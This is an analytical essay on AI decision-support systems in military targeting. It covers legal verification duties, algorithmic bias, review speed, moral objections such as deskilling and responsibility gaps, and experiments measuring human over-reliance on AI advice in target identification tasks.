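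First, someone decides which people or objects the law allows forces to attack, either one by one or as a class, such as the active members of an armed group. Then someone chooses a method for recognising members of that class and the features to look for, such as a uniform. The software or a soldier sorts a particular person into the class only after these steps. If the force does not know where the person is, it also has to find them and confirm that it has found the right person.

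Each step can put civilians in danger. If the lawyers wrongly include a group's payroll clerks in the class, even a classifier that makes no mistakes will list every clerk as a target. In Wolf's example from the other end of the process, planners gather careful evidence that a factory is a military objective, then order an attack from so high up that the pilots cannot distinguish it from similar civilian factories. He concludes that the duty to verify covers every stage. The operator at the screen therefore cannot take some of the necessary precautions, such as those needed when the features are chosen.

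The hardest cases are those in which a person's status changes. Suppose a farmer buries a bomb under a road on Monday night and is ploughing his field on Tuesday. He lost his protection from attack while he was taking part in the fighting. Even if software correctly matched his face to Monday's video, that would not establish whether forces may attack him on Tuesday. That depends on whether he is still taking part, and lawyers disagree about when participation begins and ends. It may also depend on whether he buries bombs every week as a member of an armed group.

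Surrender can change a fighter's status in seconds. Wolf's class "active members of armed group X" excludes people who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because, for example, they have surrendered or their wounds have left them defenceless. Software that analyses phone records may be able to estimate who belongs to the group, but the records don't show who is *hors de combat*. A camera system could look for raised hands or a white cloth, but it might miss a man too badly wounded to raise his arms, or mistake a wave for a surrender. Even an accurate list of members from yesterday therefore cannot settle whether attacking someone on it is lawful today.

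Buildings usually change more slowly, and software could help a good deal with them, for instance by comparing satellite images or warning that the latest picture of a supposed barracks is four years old. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* cites reported US findings that outdated data led to a school in Iran being mistaken for a military base. A headquarters could program a simple rule against striking any building that nobody has observed in the past day. The argument from inspection works better for such a rule than for proportionality, because an investigator can check whether the software applied the rule and whether the building was a school.

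Setting the classifier's threshold, however, again requires an exchange rate. Wolf notes that a stricter standard of accuracy protects civilians from misclassification but lets more real targets escape. The duty to verify does not settle this trade-off, because it covers only what is "feasible", which lawyers generally read as taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides, perhaps without realising it, how many fighters may go free to keep one civilian off the list, a number the treaty does not specify either.

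### How bias gets into the output

Bias here means systematic error that affects some groups of people more than others. *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024) traces how bias can enter at successive stages of a system's life cycle.

Bias can start in the data. Software that helps compile lists of terrorist suspects depends on examples that people have labelled. If those people treated religious devotion as a sign of extremism, the software will tend to flag devout Muslims as threats.

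Design choices can add to the problem. Project Maven, the US programme behind the Maven Smart System, began as a way of labelling data for the campaign against the Islamic State group, so its developers had particular groups of people in mind. Bode and Bhila use it to show how design choices can create risk, but they do not trace any mistaken strike to that origin. Models also tend to recognise a category less reliably when the training data contains few examples of it, which in a war might be the case for improvised ambulances.

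Using a biased system can make its bias worse. Bode and Bhila describe a hypothetical system that repeatedly flags people of one gender and appearance from one neighbourhood as suspected threats. If nobody corrects it, those flags become evidence for further flags, and operators who trust the system are unlikely to interrupt the process. It is easy to imagine this happening in a force that sends its drones wherever the last alerts came from. The bias may remain after the software is retired, because research that Bode and Bhila cite found that people can pick up a system's bias and repeat it when working without the system.

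Bias can also affect a proportionality verdict without changing the exchange rate. Suppose the depot strike would probably kill 20 people, eight of them adult men, and the data leads the program to count adult men in that district as fighters. Its estimate falls to 12 civilian deaths, or 0.25 per hour of delay. If *k* is 0.3, the program's verdict changes from excessive to lawful, and a lawyer who checked only the formula would not find the error.

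### Speed, error and the legal review

In principle, a legal review should catch mistakes like these before anyone fires. Dorsey and Bo, who concentrate on the duty to take precautions, argue that speed, system error and human bias can each distort that review. The two lawyers set out much of this reasoning a year earlier in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Bo and Dorsey, 2024), where they examined press reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza.

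Speed matters from target development onwards, where software can nominate far more targets than analysts could, but the number of reviewers does not grow with the list. If a headquarters has four legal advisers who each spend ten hours a day on reviews, 100 nominations a day leave 24 minutes for each target, and 400 leave six. At some point the review becomes a checklist step that can hardly detect any problems. Bo and Dorsey say that human judgement may then become impossible, or meaningless in practice. They add that a long list can lead to more strikes because of "action bias", the tendency to act even when doing nothing would have a better result.

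On system error, they cite a report that one set of tools was accurate 90% of the time, and infer that one in ten of the people or objects it picked out would not be a lawful target. That is correct if 90% of the people flagged were fighters. If instead the software correctly classifies 90% of fighters and 90% of civilians, the error rate among those flagged can be much higher. Suppose it screens 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters. It would flag 1,800 of the fighters and 9,800 of the 98,000 civilians, so about 84% of the people on the list would be civilians. Anyone reviewing such a list needs to know which kind of accuracy the figure describes.

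Human bias affects the approval stage most directly. Bo and Dorsey cite research suggesting that over-reliance grows with pressure and complexity, so the conditions that produce a long list of targets also make the reviewer less likely to catch errors in it. Based on the facts reported from Gaza, they find it very hard to see how commanders could be meeting their duty to verify targets.

That conclusion depends on press accounts whose accuracy is disputed and on psychological research mostly from other settings. Armies also rushed targeting decisions long before they had this software, and Bo and Dorsey do not compare error rates with and without it. Most of their criticism would not apply to a force that used the same tools to make fewer, better-checked nominations. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise warns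 that using these systems to speed up parts of the targeting cycle may encourage people to rely on outputs that nobody has verified.

The legal point about speed holds even if some of the reporting is wrong. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a party that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. Unlike a crew under missile attack, a headquarters that wants 400 targets by midnight has created its own shortage of time. It could work out how long a proper check takes and limit nominations to what its four lawyers can handle.

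## Moral arguments about judgement, responsibility and lost skill

Even if a headquarters limits its nominations to what its four lawyers can check, and its software works from accurate, current data, people could still have moral objections to relying on that software. They might say that it misses things a wise commander would notice, that it makes a terrible choice look like a solved problem, that it leaves nobody responsible for the deaths, or that officers who use it for years lose the ability to judge for themselves. More accurate software would resolve some of these objections, but others would apply even if it never made a mistake.

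### Practical wisdom

Many people fear that automation will remove moral know-how from war. *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) illustrates that know-how with a story from Paul Scharre, who served in a US Army sniper team in Afghanistan. In 2004, villagers spotted the team while it was scouting Taliban infiltration routes on the border with Pakistan. A girl of about five or six then came up the trail with a couple of goats, acting as a lookout for Taliban fighters. Scharre wrote that she was technically a lawful target, but that nobody even raised the idea of shooting her.

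Software could have correctly labelled the girl an enemy lookout and, on Scharre's reading of the law, reported that the team was allowed to shoot. But it would have left out that she was a small child, which mattered most to the soldiers. Aristotle called the ability to notice such things and act well on them *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. The argument from practical wisdom is that good decisions in war depend on noticing what matters in situations nobody foresaw, and that nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. Software that applies a fixed list will therefore eventually miss something, and so will a commander who defers to it.

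In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, the philosophers Wood and Rebera (2026) describe the "naked soldier", an enemy who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine when someone gets him in their sights. He is a legitimate target, yet the sight of him may make a person hesitate. Wood and Rebera take no position on whether shooting him is wrong, but they say that a system built to identify targets would not register any reason to hesitate. They also suggest that engineers would probably have programmed this sensitivity already if it could be written down as rules.

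That last point is weak, because engineers no longer need to write a skill down in order to build it. Nobody can state the rules for recognising a face, but software learned to do it from examples. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* reports that its author has changed position since 2014 and now thinks recent progress suggests that it should be possible to train an AI to act ethically. A current language model given a description of the girl and her goats would very likely mention her age. The second premise therefore holds for rule lists such as the one in Arkin's ethical governor, but is much less secure for systems that learn. Even those systems can respond only to the information they receive. If the sensor report says only "one enemy lookout, moving north", they cannot take into account that the lookout is a child.

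Human intuition also fails, as it did when trained marines at Haditha and the trained crew of the Vincennes made quick judgements in situations they thought they understood. Wood and Rebera accept that users of decision support systems are prone to action bias, confirmation bias and automation bias, but reply that training and experience can improve intuition. That is plausible where people find out whether they were right, but an officer who approves strikes from hundreds of miles away may never learn who was in the building.

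Wood and Rebera also think that operators can apply good judgement to the software itself. An operator who cannot see how a system works can still learn how it tends to behave, as an animal handler learns to read an animal, and can sense when it is near its limits. But developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, as Wood and Rebera point out, and the operator then has to learn how the new version behaves.

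The argument establishes that a correct label and a verdict that the attack is lawful are not, even together, sufficient reason to kill someone. Experiments are needed to find out whether officers notice more of the other reasons than software does, and better software could change the answer.

### Tragedy

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, considers whether a state should use force at all, a bigger decision than whether to carry out a single strike. In the just war tradition, a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. Renic thinks software that estimates probabilities is less suited to judging that prospect than it appears, because calculation tends to hide the tragic character of war. Foresight is limited, uncertainty never goes away, and sometimes no available option is good.

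One part of the argument concerns uncertainty. If a program gives Ukraine a 60% chance of success (an invented figure), the estimate depends on a definition of success that the percentage doesn't show. Renic lists three possible definitions: retaking Crimea, recovering all the territory Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. During the Vietnam War, American leaders relied on statistics that were often inaccurate or irrelevant, used the enemy body count as a measure of victory, and underestimated how long North Vietnam would keep fighting. In Libya in 2011, software would probably have forecast a quick NATO victory, which would have been correct about the fighting but no help in predicting the political collapse that followed.

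The other part concerns wrongs that remain after a justified decision. Suppose destroying the fuel depot is proportionate and the commander is right to order the strike. It still kills the 20 people in the apartments, who had done nothing to deserve it. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) describes such harms as carrying "moral residue" and denies that leaders ever get to choose between clean and unclean options. A commander who sees "proportionate" on a screen may conclude that there is nothing to regret. Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems*, fears that automated casualty estimates will reduce lives to data points. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, warn that an illusion of precision can mask moral disengagement.

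The best reply comes partly from Renic, who describes the human record as dismal. Leaders have overestimated their chances of victory for as long as there have been wars, and have started them out of revenge, fear and frustration. The Vietnam example also supports both sides, since people hid a war behind numbers long before this software existed. Nor does refusing to calculate free anyone from blame. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* argues that leaders who abstain when better options are available accept avoidable harm for the sake of their own moral safety. If a tool could have shown that the bridge would do as well as the depot, the commander who declined to look at it bears some responsibility for the avoidable harm.

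Better forecasts and more accurate displays would deal with much of the complaint about uncertainty. A program could show a range of 10 to 30 deaths instead of an average of 20, or give separate odds for each meaning of success. Accuracy would not address the complaint about residue, because the deaths still happen even if the forecast is perfect. But that complaint is about how a commander should regard the decision, and isn't a reason to make it without the software. Renic's recommendations fit this reading. He wants governments to leave enough room in the process for people to deliberate, and to test for when users become unable or unwilling to question the system.

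### Moral buffering

Moral buffering means feeling less responsible for a decision because a machine stands between the person and the act. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that the interface of any system that can harm people may have this effect. The screen distances the user from the victims, and an automated recommendation can look like somebody else's decision. Cummings also worries about small design choices, such as the cheerful cartoon dog used as a help feature in one military tool for planning missile strikes.

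One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a program hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it before deciding whether to withdraw life support. But if its estimates keep proving right, overworked staff may come to treat its output as the default and tell themselves the computer made the decision. Cummings presents this as a risk and does not document a hospital where it happened.

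The paper's evidence for buffering is indirect. In Milgram's obedience experiments, 70% of participants refused to give electric shocks when they could see the victim, but only 35% refused when the victim was out of sight. This supports the claim about distance, but that claim applies equally to an artillery crew with a paper map. For computers, Cummings cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Interviews with so few students about hypothetical blame cannot establish what commanders feel after a strike.

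Greater accuracy could make buffering worse, since people have more reason to defer to a system that is usually right. Holding people accountable seems a more promising remedy. Cummings describes a flight-simulator experiment in which participants who had to justify their performance made fewer commission and omission errors. She also suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because individuals tend to make less effort when a group shares a task. This advice conflicts somewhat with the case for having lawyers and analysts check one another's work, but a force could have many people check a strike and still require one of them to defend it.

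### The responsibility gap

A commander can feel innocent and still be guilty, so buffering does not by itself mean that responsibility has disappeared. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible because a machine shaped the decision. Philosophers have debated such gaps since at least 2004, mostly with learning machines and autonomous weapons in mind. Applied to advice, the argument goes as follows:

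1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. When an opaque system gives wrong advice, the commander may have been unable to foresee the error, and the developers may have been unable to foresee how the force would use the system.
3. Nobody can sensibly blame the software.

If all three are true, a family can die in a wrongful attack for which no one is to blame.

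The usual reply is that commanders have always relied on advice from intelligence officers and lawyers and have still remained responsible. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, say in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) that AI can act as a "trusted staff officer" as long as the commander decides. Wood and Rebera likewise hold that using a machine may redistribute responsibility among people but never eliminates it.

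The comparison between AI and a staff officer is imperfect. Unlike an AI system, an officer knows that careless advice can lead to a court martial. The Australian Army Research Centre calls AI "different in kind" from earlier technology because it invites people to delegate steps of a decision to opaque models that work at great speed and scale. A commander can get to know five staff officers, but cannot become familiar with the thousands of labelled pictures used to train a system that recommends targets.

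Even so, the second premise is often false when software only advises. A commander who reads "command post, 91%" can foresee that the building may be something else, and is at fault if they approve the strike without checking. The premise is true when the commander checked everything feasible and was still wrong. But that can also happen with an honest human informant, and most people would call it a terrible accident, so software does not seem to create a new kind of responsibility gap in such cases.

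A more realistic danger is blaming the wrong person. Suppose a major has six minutes to review a target that turns out to be a clinic. Before that, someone labelled the training data, someone else set the threshold, an official bought the system, and a general demanded 400 targets by midnight. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which human operators take the blame for errors that were not entirely theirs. Naming the major formally settles who is responsible, but it would be fairer to record who made each of the earlier choices and hold them to account as well. Ringquist and Thompson discuss a related case, a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will kill one group of people or another. They argue that someone who designs a program to choose the track shares responsibility for whoever the trolley hits.

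A more accurate system would cause fewer wrongful deaths, which matters more than assigning blame. But armed forces would still have to decide who is accountable for the remaining wrongful deaths, preferably before first using the system in a strike.

### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Vallor (2013) argues in *The Future of Military Virtue* that handing decisions about the use of force to machines would deprive soldiers of important moral skill, even if the machines judged better than the best-trained soldiers, as Arkin hopes. She thinks people acquire moral skill as they acquire other skills, by practising, making mistakes and getting corrections from those who are better at it. If machines make the decisions that used to provide this practice, soldiers will lose the skill or never develop it. Vallor calls this moral deskilling, by analogy with machinists whose craft lost its value when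 factories automated their tools.

Vallor gives two main reasons to care about the loss of moral skill. First, the skill is worth having for its own sake, even when a machine could produce the same outcome. Second, a person who supervises a system and may veto its advice needs to be good at the kind of decision under review, and nobody gets good at decisions they no longer make. Her example is an algorithm, developed at West Point with US Army funding, for ranking the most valuable targets in a terrorist network. She considers a case where officers also let software decide whether to kill or capture each person, and when and with what weapon. She asks what moral skill those officers would still be using, or whether their job would simply be to pass the output down the chain of command.

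Klaus extends the worry about lost skill to headquarters staff, who could lose the ability to assess intelligence reports by hand and then need it when the system fails. Ringquist and Thompson add that deferring is itself a habit. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, and by the same reasoning an officer who repeatedly accepts recommendations without thinking becomes used to deferring.

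The most serious reply is Hovd's objection that Vallor's argument requires military virtue to be a separate kind of virtue that people can learn only in war. If that were true, a civilian legislature could not judge its army's conduct, and most modern soldiers would have far too little experience of war to develop any virtue. Hovd cites one of Vallor's own heroes, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson, who landed between American troops and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Thompson grew up in a Georgia family that denounced racism, and he had been a boy scout and an active churchgoer, so he seems to have brought much of his moral skill to Vietnam.

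This argument is persuasive about courage and decency, but less so about the narrower skill of deciding whether delaying an armoured column by two days justifies 20 civilian deaths, which people don't learn in groups like the scouts.

Hovd thinks deskilling is more likely to come from institutions than from individuals. A basketball star can become less effective overnight when the league changes its rules, without having forgotten anything. Similarly, a perceptive military lawyer may become less effective when suddenly given only six minutes for each target. If Hovd is right, ethics training would do little to help that lawyer, and the force should change the workload instead.

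Other replies also leave part of the problem unsolved. Rebera and Wood (2025) cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine as evidence that the martial virtues still matter when soldiers fight from a distance. But if those pilots decide for themselves whom to attack, they are getting the practice that Vallor fears others will lose. In their 2026 paper, Wood and Rebera propose that commanders avoid opaque systems by default and delegate only when they would otherwise run out of judgement, which they treat as a limited resource like fuel. A commander who has delegated anything should end the day with almost no judgement left, or else he or she delegated too much. This rule would preserve practice, but it would leave an exhausted commander with almost nothing in reserve for a surprise at midnight, and exhausted people may be poor judges of how much they have left.

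### Evidence on lost skill

Vallor calls deskilling an empirical question whose answer depends on how people use a technology. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual papers and narrative reviews. Vallor's argument about soldiers is a forecast and includes no measurements of soldiers before and after they started using such systems. Ringquist and Thompson describe Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza but explicitly do not address whether the leaders involved lost any moral skill.

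Medicine has better data on lost skill, though the results conflict. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of doctors who used an AI aid to find growths during colonoscopies. When working without the aid, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before they began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats the drop as only a warning sign, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

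A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI aid, while they used it and after they stopped. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they had the aid and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For the inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%, but this difference nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each procedure. The trial does not rule out deskilling. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall found in Poland, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The aid had also not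 improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it.

Finding a polyp is also very different from deciding whether an attack is excessive. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is closer in subject. Its 53 participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their views. Their ratings moved in the intended direction and had moved further two weeks later. This suggests that a machine's influence on moral judgement can outlast the conversation. It doesn't show a loss of skill, because people can change their opinions without getting worse at forming them.

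### Software that asks questions

Software might help people exercise their judgement instead of replacing it. Vallor suggests systems that alert soldiers to morally important features of the battlefield, or that give them feedback on how well their pattern of decisions matches military norms. Johnson (2026), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, similarly wants systems that support human decisions without replacing them, with safeguards such as mandatory override mechanisms and context-specific training.

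In the case of the fuel depot, such a tool could withhold its estimate until the officer has entered who lives in the apartments, how many of them are likely to be at home at that hour, and what new information would justify calling off the strike. It would then show its figures and mark where they differ from the officer's. The officer would get practice and some feedback. A record of a named person's reasons should also make it harder to say that the computer decided.

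The method takes time, so it would not suit a crew under missile attack. Officers in a hurry might also paste in the same answers every night. A list of questions is itself a set of fixed criteria, so an officer who has answered ten good ones may not think to ask about something the list omits, such as a child with goats.

Armed forces could test whether such tools work by copying the Norwegian design. They could measure what officers notice in realistic cases, then give one group software that gives verdicts and another group software that prompts them with questions. After a year, they could take both tools away and measure again. Scoring would be difficult because experts disagree about what is excessive, but it would be easier to score whether an officer noticed that the school next to the depot had reopened.

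## Experiments on reliance when identifying targets

Several teams have tested for over-reliance by giving people advice that was sometimes wrong on tasks that loosely resemble target identification. In two American experiments, people gave up their own judgement in most of the cases where a robot contradicted it, while in an Australian one, labels on a screen had no detectable effect on trainee officers. These results seem to conflict, but the conflict looks smaller after accounting for what the participants could see for themselves and what each percentage counts.

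### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), had 9,000 adult participants, about 1,000 from each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

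Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features partly or completely hidden.

After each answer, a supposed teammate gave an opinion, and the participant could keep the answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether its opinion was right. In some rounds, the participant received no opinion and the first answer stood.

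Participants switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received an opinion. When the opinion came from an algorithm, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz answers, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background. Their model predicts a switching rate of 20% for people with the lowest score, 25% for people with somewhat more background, and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. On their account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

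The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. The fall in switching from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people resisted more bad advice, or that they ignored more good advice. In a separate analysis of people who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches by those with the least AI background corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that knowledge makes people more selective, but very few people were at the top of the scale. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly.

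Another problem is that participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, or 53%, when guessing would get 50%. Many of them had therefore just learned that they did hardly better than chance. It is sensible for such a person to switch to the answer of a well-tested algorithm, even if the algorithm turns out to be wrong. The participants seem to have reasoned roughly this way. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time on an algorithm's advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

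People switched most often when the advice came from a human analyst with extensive training. Some of what looks like automation bias in this task may therefore be ordinary deference to a colleague they expect to know more.

### The West Point comparison

These findings do not establish how soldiers behave. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

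The main comparison included only the easier rounds in which an algorithm gave advice, since participants could check the visible features against a guide. Participants made an over-reliance error when they switched to a wrong answer that the algorithm had suggested.

| Easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
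| Those switches as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted share of wrong-advice rounds (regression) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Right advice, no switch, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two pairs of error rates describe the same behaviour, but one pair is a share of all rounds and the other is a share of the rounds with wrong advice, which were about half of the total. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds brought wrong advice, their 20 errors are 7.8% of those rounds, and the public's 143 errors are 18.0% of about 796. The regression includes only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its estimates are slightly different, at 8.3% for cadets (95% range 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), and the ranges do not overlap. Rates based only on rounds with wrong advice better show how often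 a wrong output will persuade someone, which is what a commander would want to know.

The last row of the table, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, is harder to interpret. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. But the 45% is also a share of all rounds, and the advice was correct in only about half of them. Taken literally, this means participants rejected about 90% of the correct advice they received. The count apparently includes every round in which the advice was correct and the participant did not switch, even if the participant had already given the same answer. A cadet who answered "enemy", got "enemy" from the algorithm and kept that answer would therefore be counted as rejecting the advice.

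Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. This is probably a bigger problem when comparing the groups. The cadets were better at the task, so more of their 44.4% is likely to be simple agreement. They may well have rejected good advice less often than the public did, but readers could not tell from the published totals.

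### Why the cadets did better

The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52%. This difference in skill could by itself explain much of the gap in reliance, since people who can identify the aircraft have less reason to take advice. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of skill's effect.

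The two groups also answered three years apart. The public took part in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has not changed much since. This is plausible for the population as a whole but less so for university-educated people under 26, who are among the most likely to have used chatbots in those years. The cadets were also 72% male, compared with 43% of the public sample, and the public came from nine countries. Of the invited cadets, 45% completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit.

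Of the possible explanations, training matters most for armed forces. West Point teaches every cadet something about AI, and 14% of the cadets answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the full public sample. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) gives this explanation in its headline. But participants received no training in the experiment, and in the regression the index of AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, so it did not capture whatever protected the cadets. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

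Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had finished its testing, and Kahn and colleagues also see this as good calibration. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the experiment assigned right and wrong answers at random, so the adviser with "extensive testing" was no more accurate than the one still in testing. A description was enough to change what trained people did, whether or not it was true. That should worry a force that buys software based on its maker's test results.

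The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants could correct an answer only after getting advice. The West Point result therefore does not show what a cadet would do if a bus drove into the target area and no warning appeared.

### Labels in an Australian shoot/no-shoot task

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes an experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The 81 trainee officers who took part had to decide whether to fire, whereas the aircraft task requires a classification. Each trainee watched 12 of 24 short scenes filmed with actors. The trainees played a gunner who controls a remote weapon from 500 metres away and protects colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Civilians in the area carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not make somebody an enemy. The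 gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

In one set of scenes, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin and produced a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past and produced a gun or a phone. Labels like those that image-recognition software puts on a video feed were correct in a third of the scenes, wrong in a third, and absent in a third. The right decision was to shoot the people with a rifle or gun and spare the rest.

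The first 54 trainees watched clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that labels have no effect. The study's estimates are in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), and when its authors convert them to probabilities, moving from a wrong label to a right one counts as two units. For the clear scenes with the rifle and the camera, the coefficient for a correct label is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21. The 95% range for the change is then

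2 × (0.00 ± 1.96 × 0.21), or about −0.82 to +0.82

If trainees who see a wrong label decide correctly 70% of the time, the experiment could not rule out that a right label would lower that to 51% or raise it to 84%. For the blurred version, where the coefficient is 0.14 and the standard error 0.30, the range is 49% to 91%. Those were the study's more precise estimates. The experiment could easily have missed a difference as large as the one between the cadets and the public.

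The trainees also had good reasons to ignore the labels. They learned in the briefing that the labels could be wrong, according to *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter article on the same experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. Half of the labels in the full set of scenes were wrong, and the trainees could often see the mistakes. Many said that they stopped trusting the labels after the first one. Labels that are right half the time give no information about whether someone is holding a weapon, so a trainee who disregarded them was well calibrated.

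The trainees could not always rely on their own eyes either. The camera had an unusual shape. According to the study's model, when the actor wore military clothes and the label was wrong, trainees watching clear footage decided correctly 94% of the time if the object was a rifle, but only 32% if it was the camera. This means they would have shot about two-thirds of the people holding a camera in clear footage, and about 80% in blurred footage.

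Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nonetheless describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot. They report that in clear footage the trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. But half the scenes called for shooting and half for holding fire, so those figures would give an overall accuracy of about 82.5%, and the study reports 77.6%. The numbers make more sense if 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, nearly a third of the shots hit somebody who was no threat.

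A reliable "camera" label might have prevented many of those shootings, and this is where such software could do the most good. The model cannot show whether the label would have done so, because it estimates a single label effect for rifles and cameras together. The trainees might not have welcomed the help, since they remained confident even when they were wrong and were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage.

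### Random advice about killing

The strongest evidence of over-trust comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Its first experiment had 135 participants, mostly undergraduates, and its second had 423 American adults recruited online. The participants pretended to command an armed drone. Before starting, they saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes. The researchers told them that failing to kill enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

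In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot then gave its own answer, and the participant answered again and chose whether to launch a missile. The robot's answers were random, and disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds whether or not the participant was right.

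| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept it when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The decision to kill followed the identification. When the robot disagreed, participants acted against their own first judgement in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second. The 41.3% is worse than guessing because, when people are usually right, a robot that contradicts them at random will mostly contradict right answers.

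The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. In the online experiment, participants changed 65.1% of their answers when contradicted by a machine that gave its opinions in a text box, and 67.9% when contradicted by a talking humanoid. Participants' confidence in their first answers mattered more. In the first experiment, it averaged 66% among those who kept their answers and 49% among those who changed them.

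By the usual definition, this was over-reliance, because random advice deserves no weight. But it was less foolish than it sounds, because the participants never learned whether any answer was right and so had little way to discover that the robot was useless. Someone who is right 65% of the time should expect to disagree with a robot that is right 90% of the time in about 38% of rounds, or four or five out of 12, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. The random robot disagreed in six. Nobody could reliably tell a good robot from a useless one by a difference that small. The robot's warning that it could be wrong didn't help participants tell them apart, because a good robot can be wrong too.

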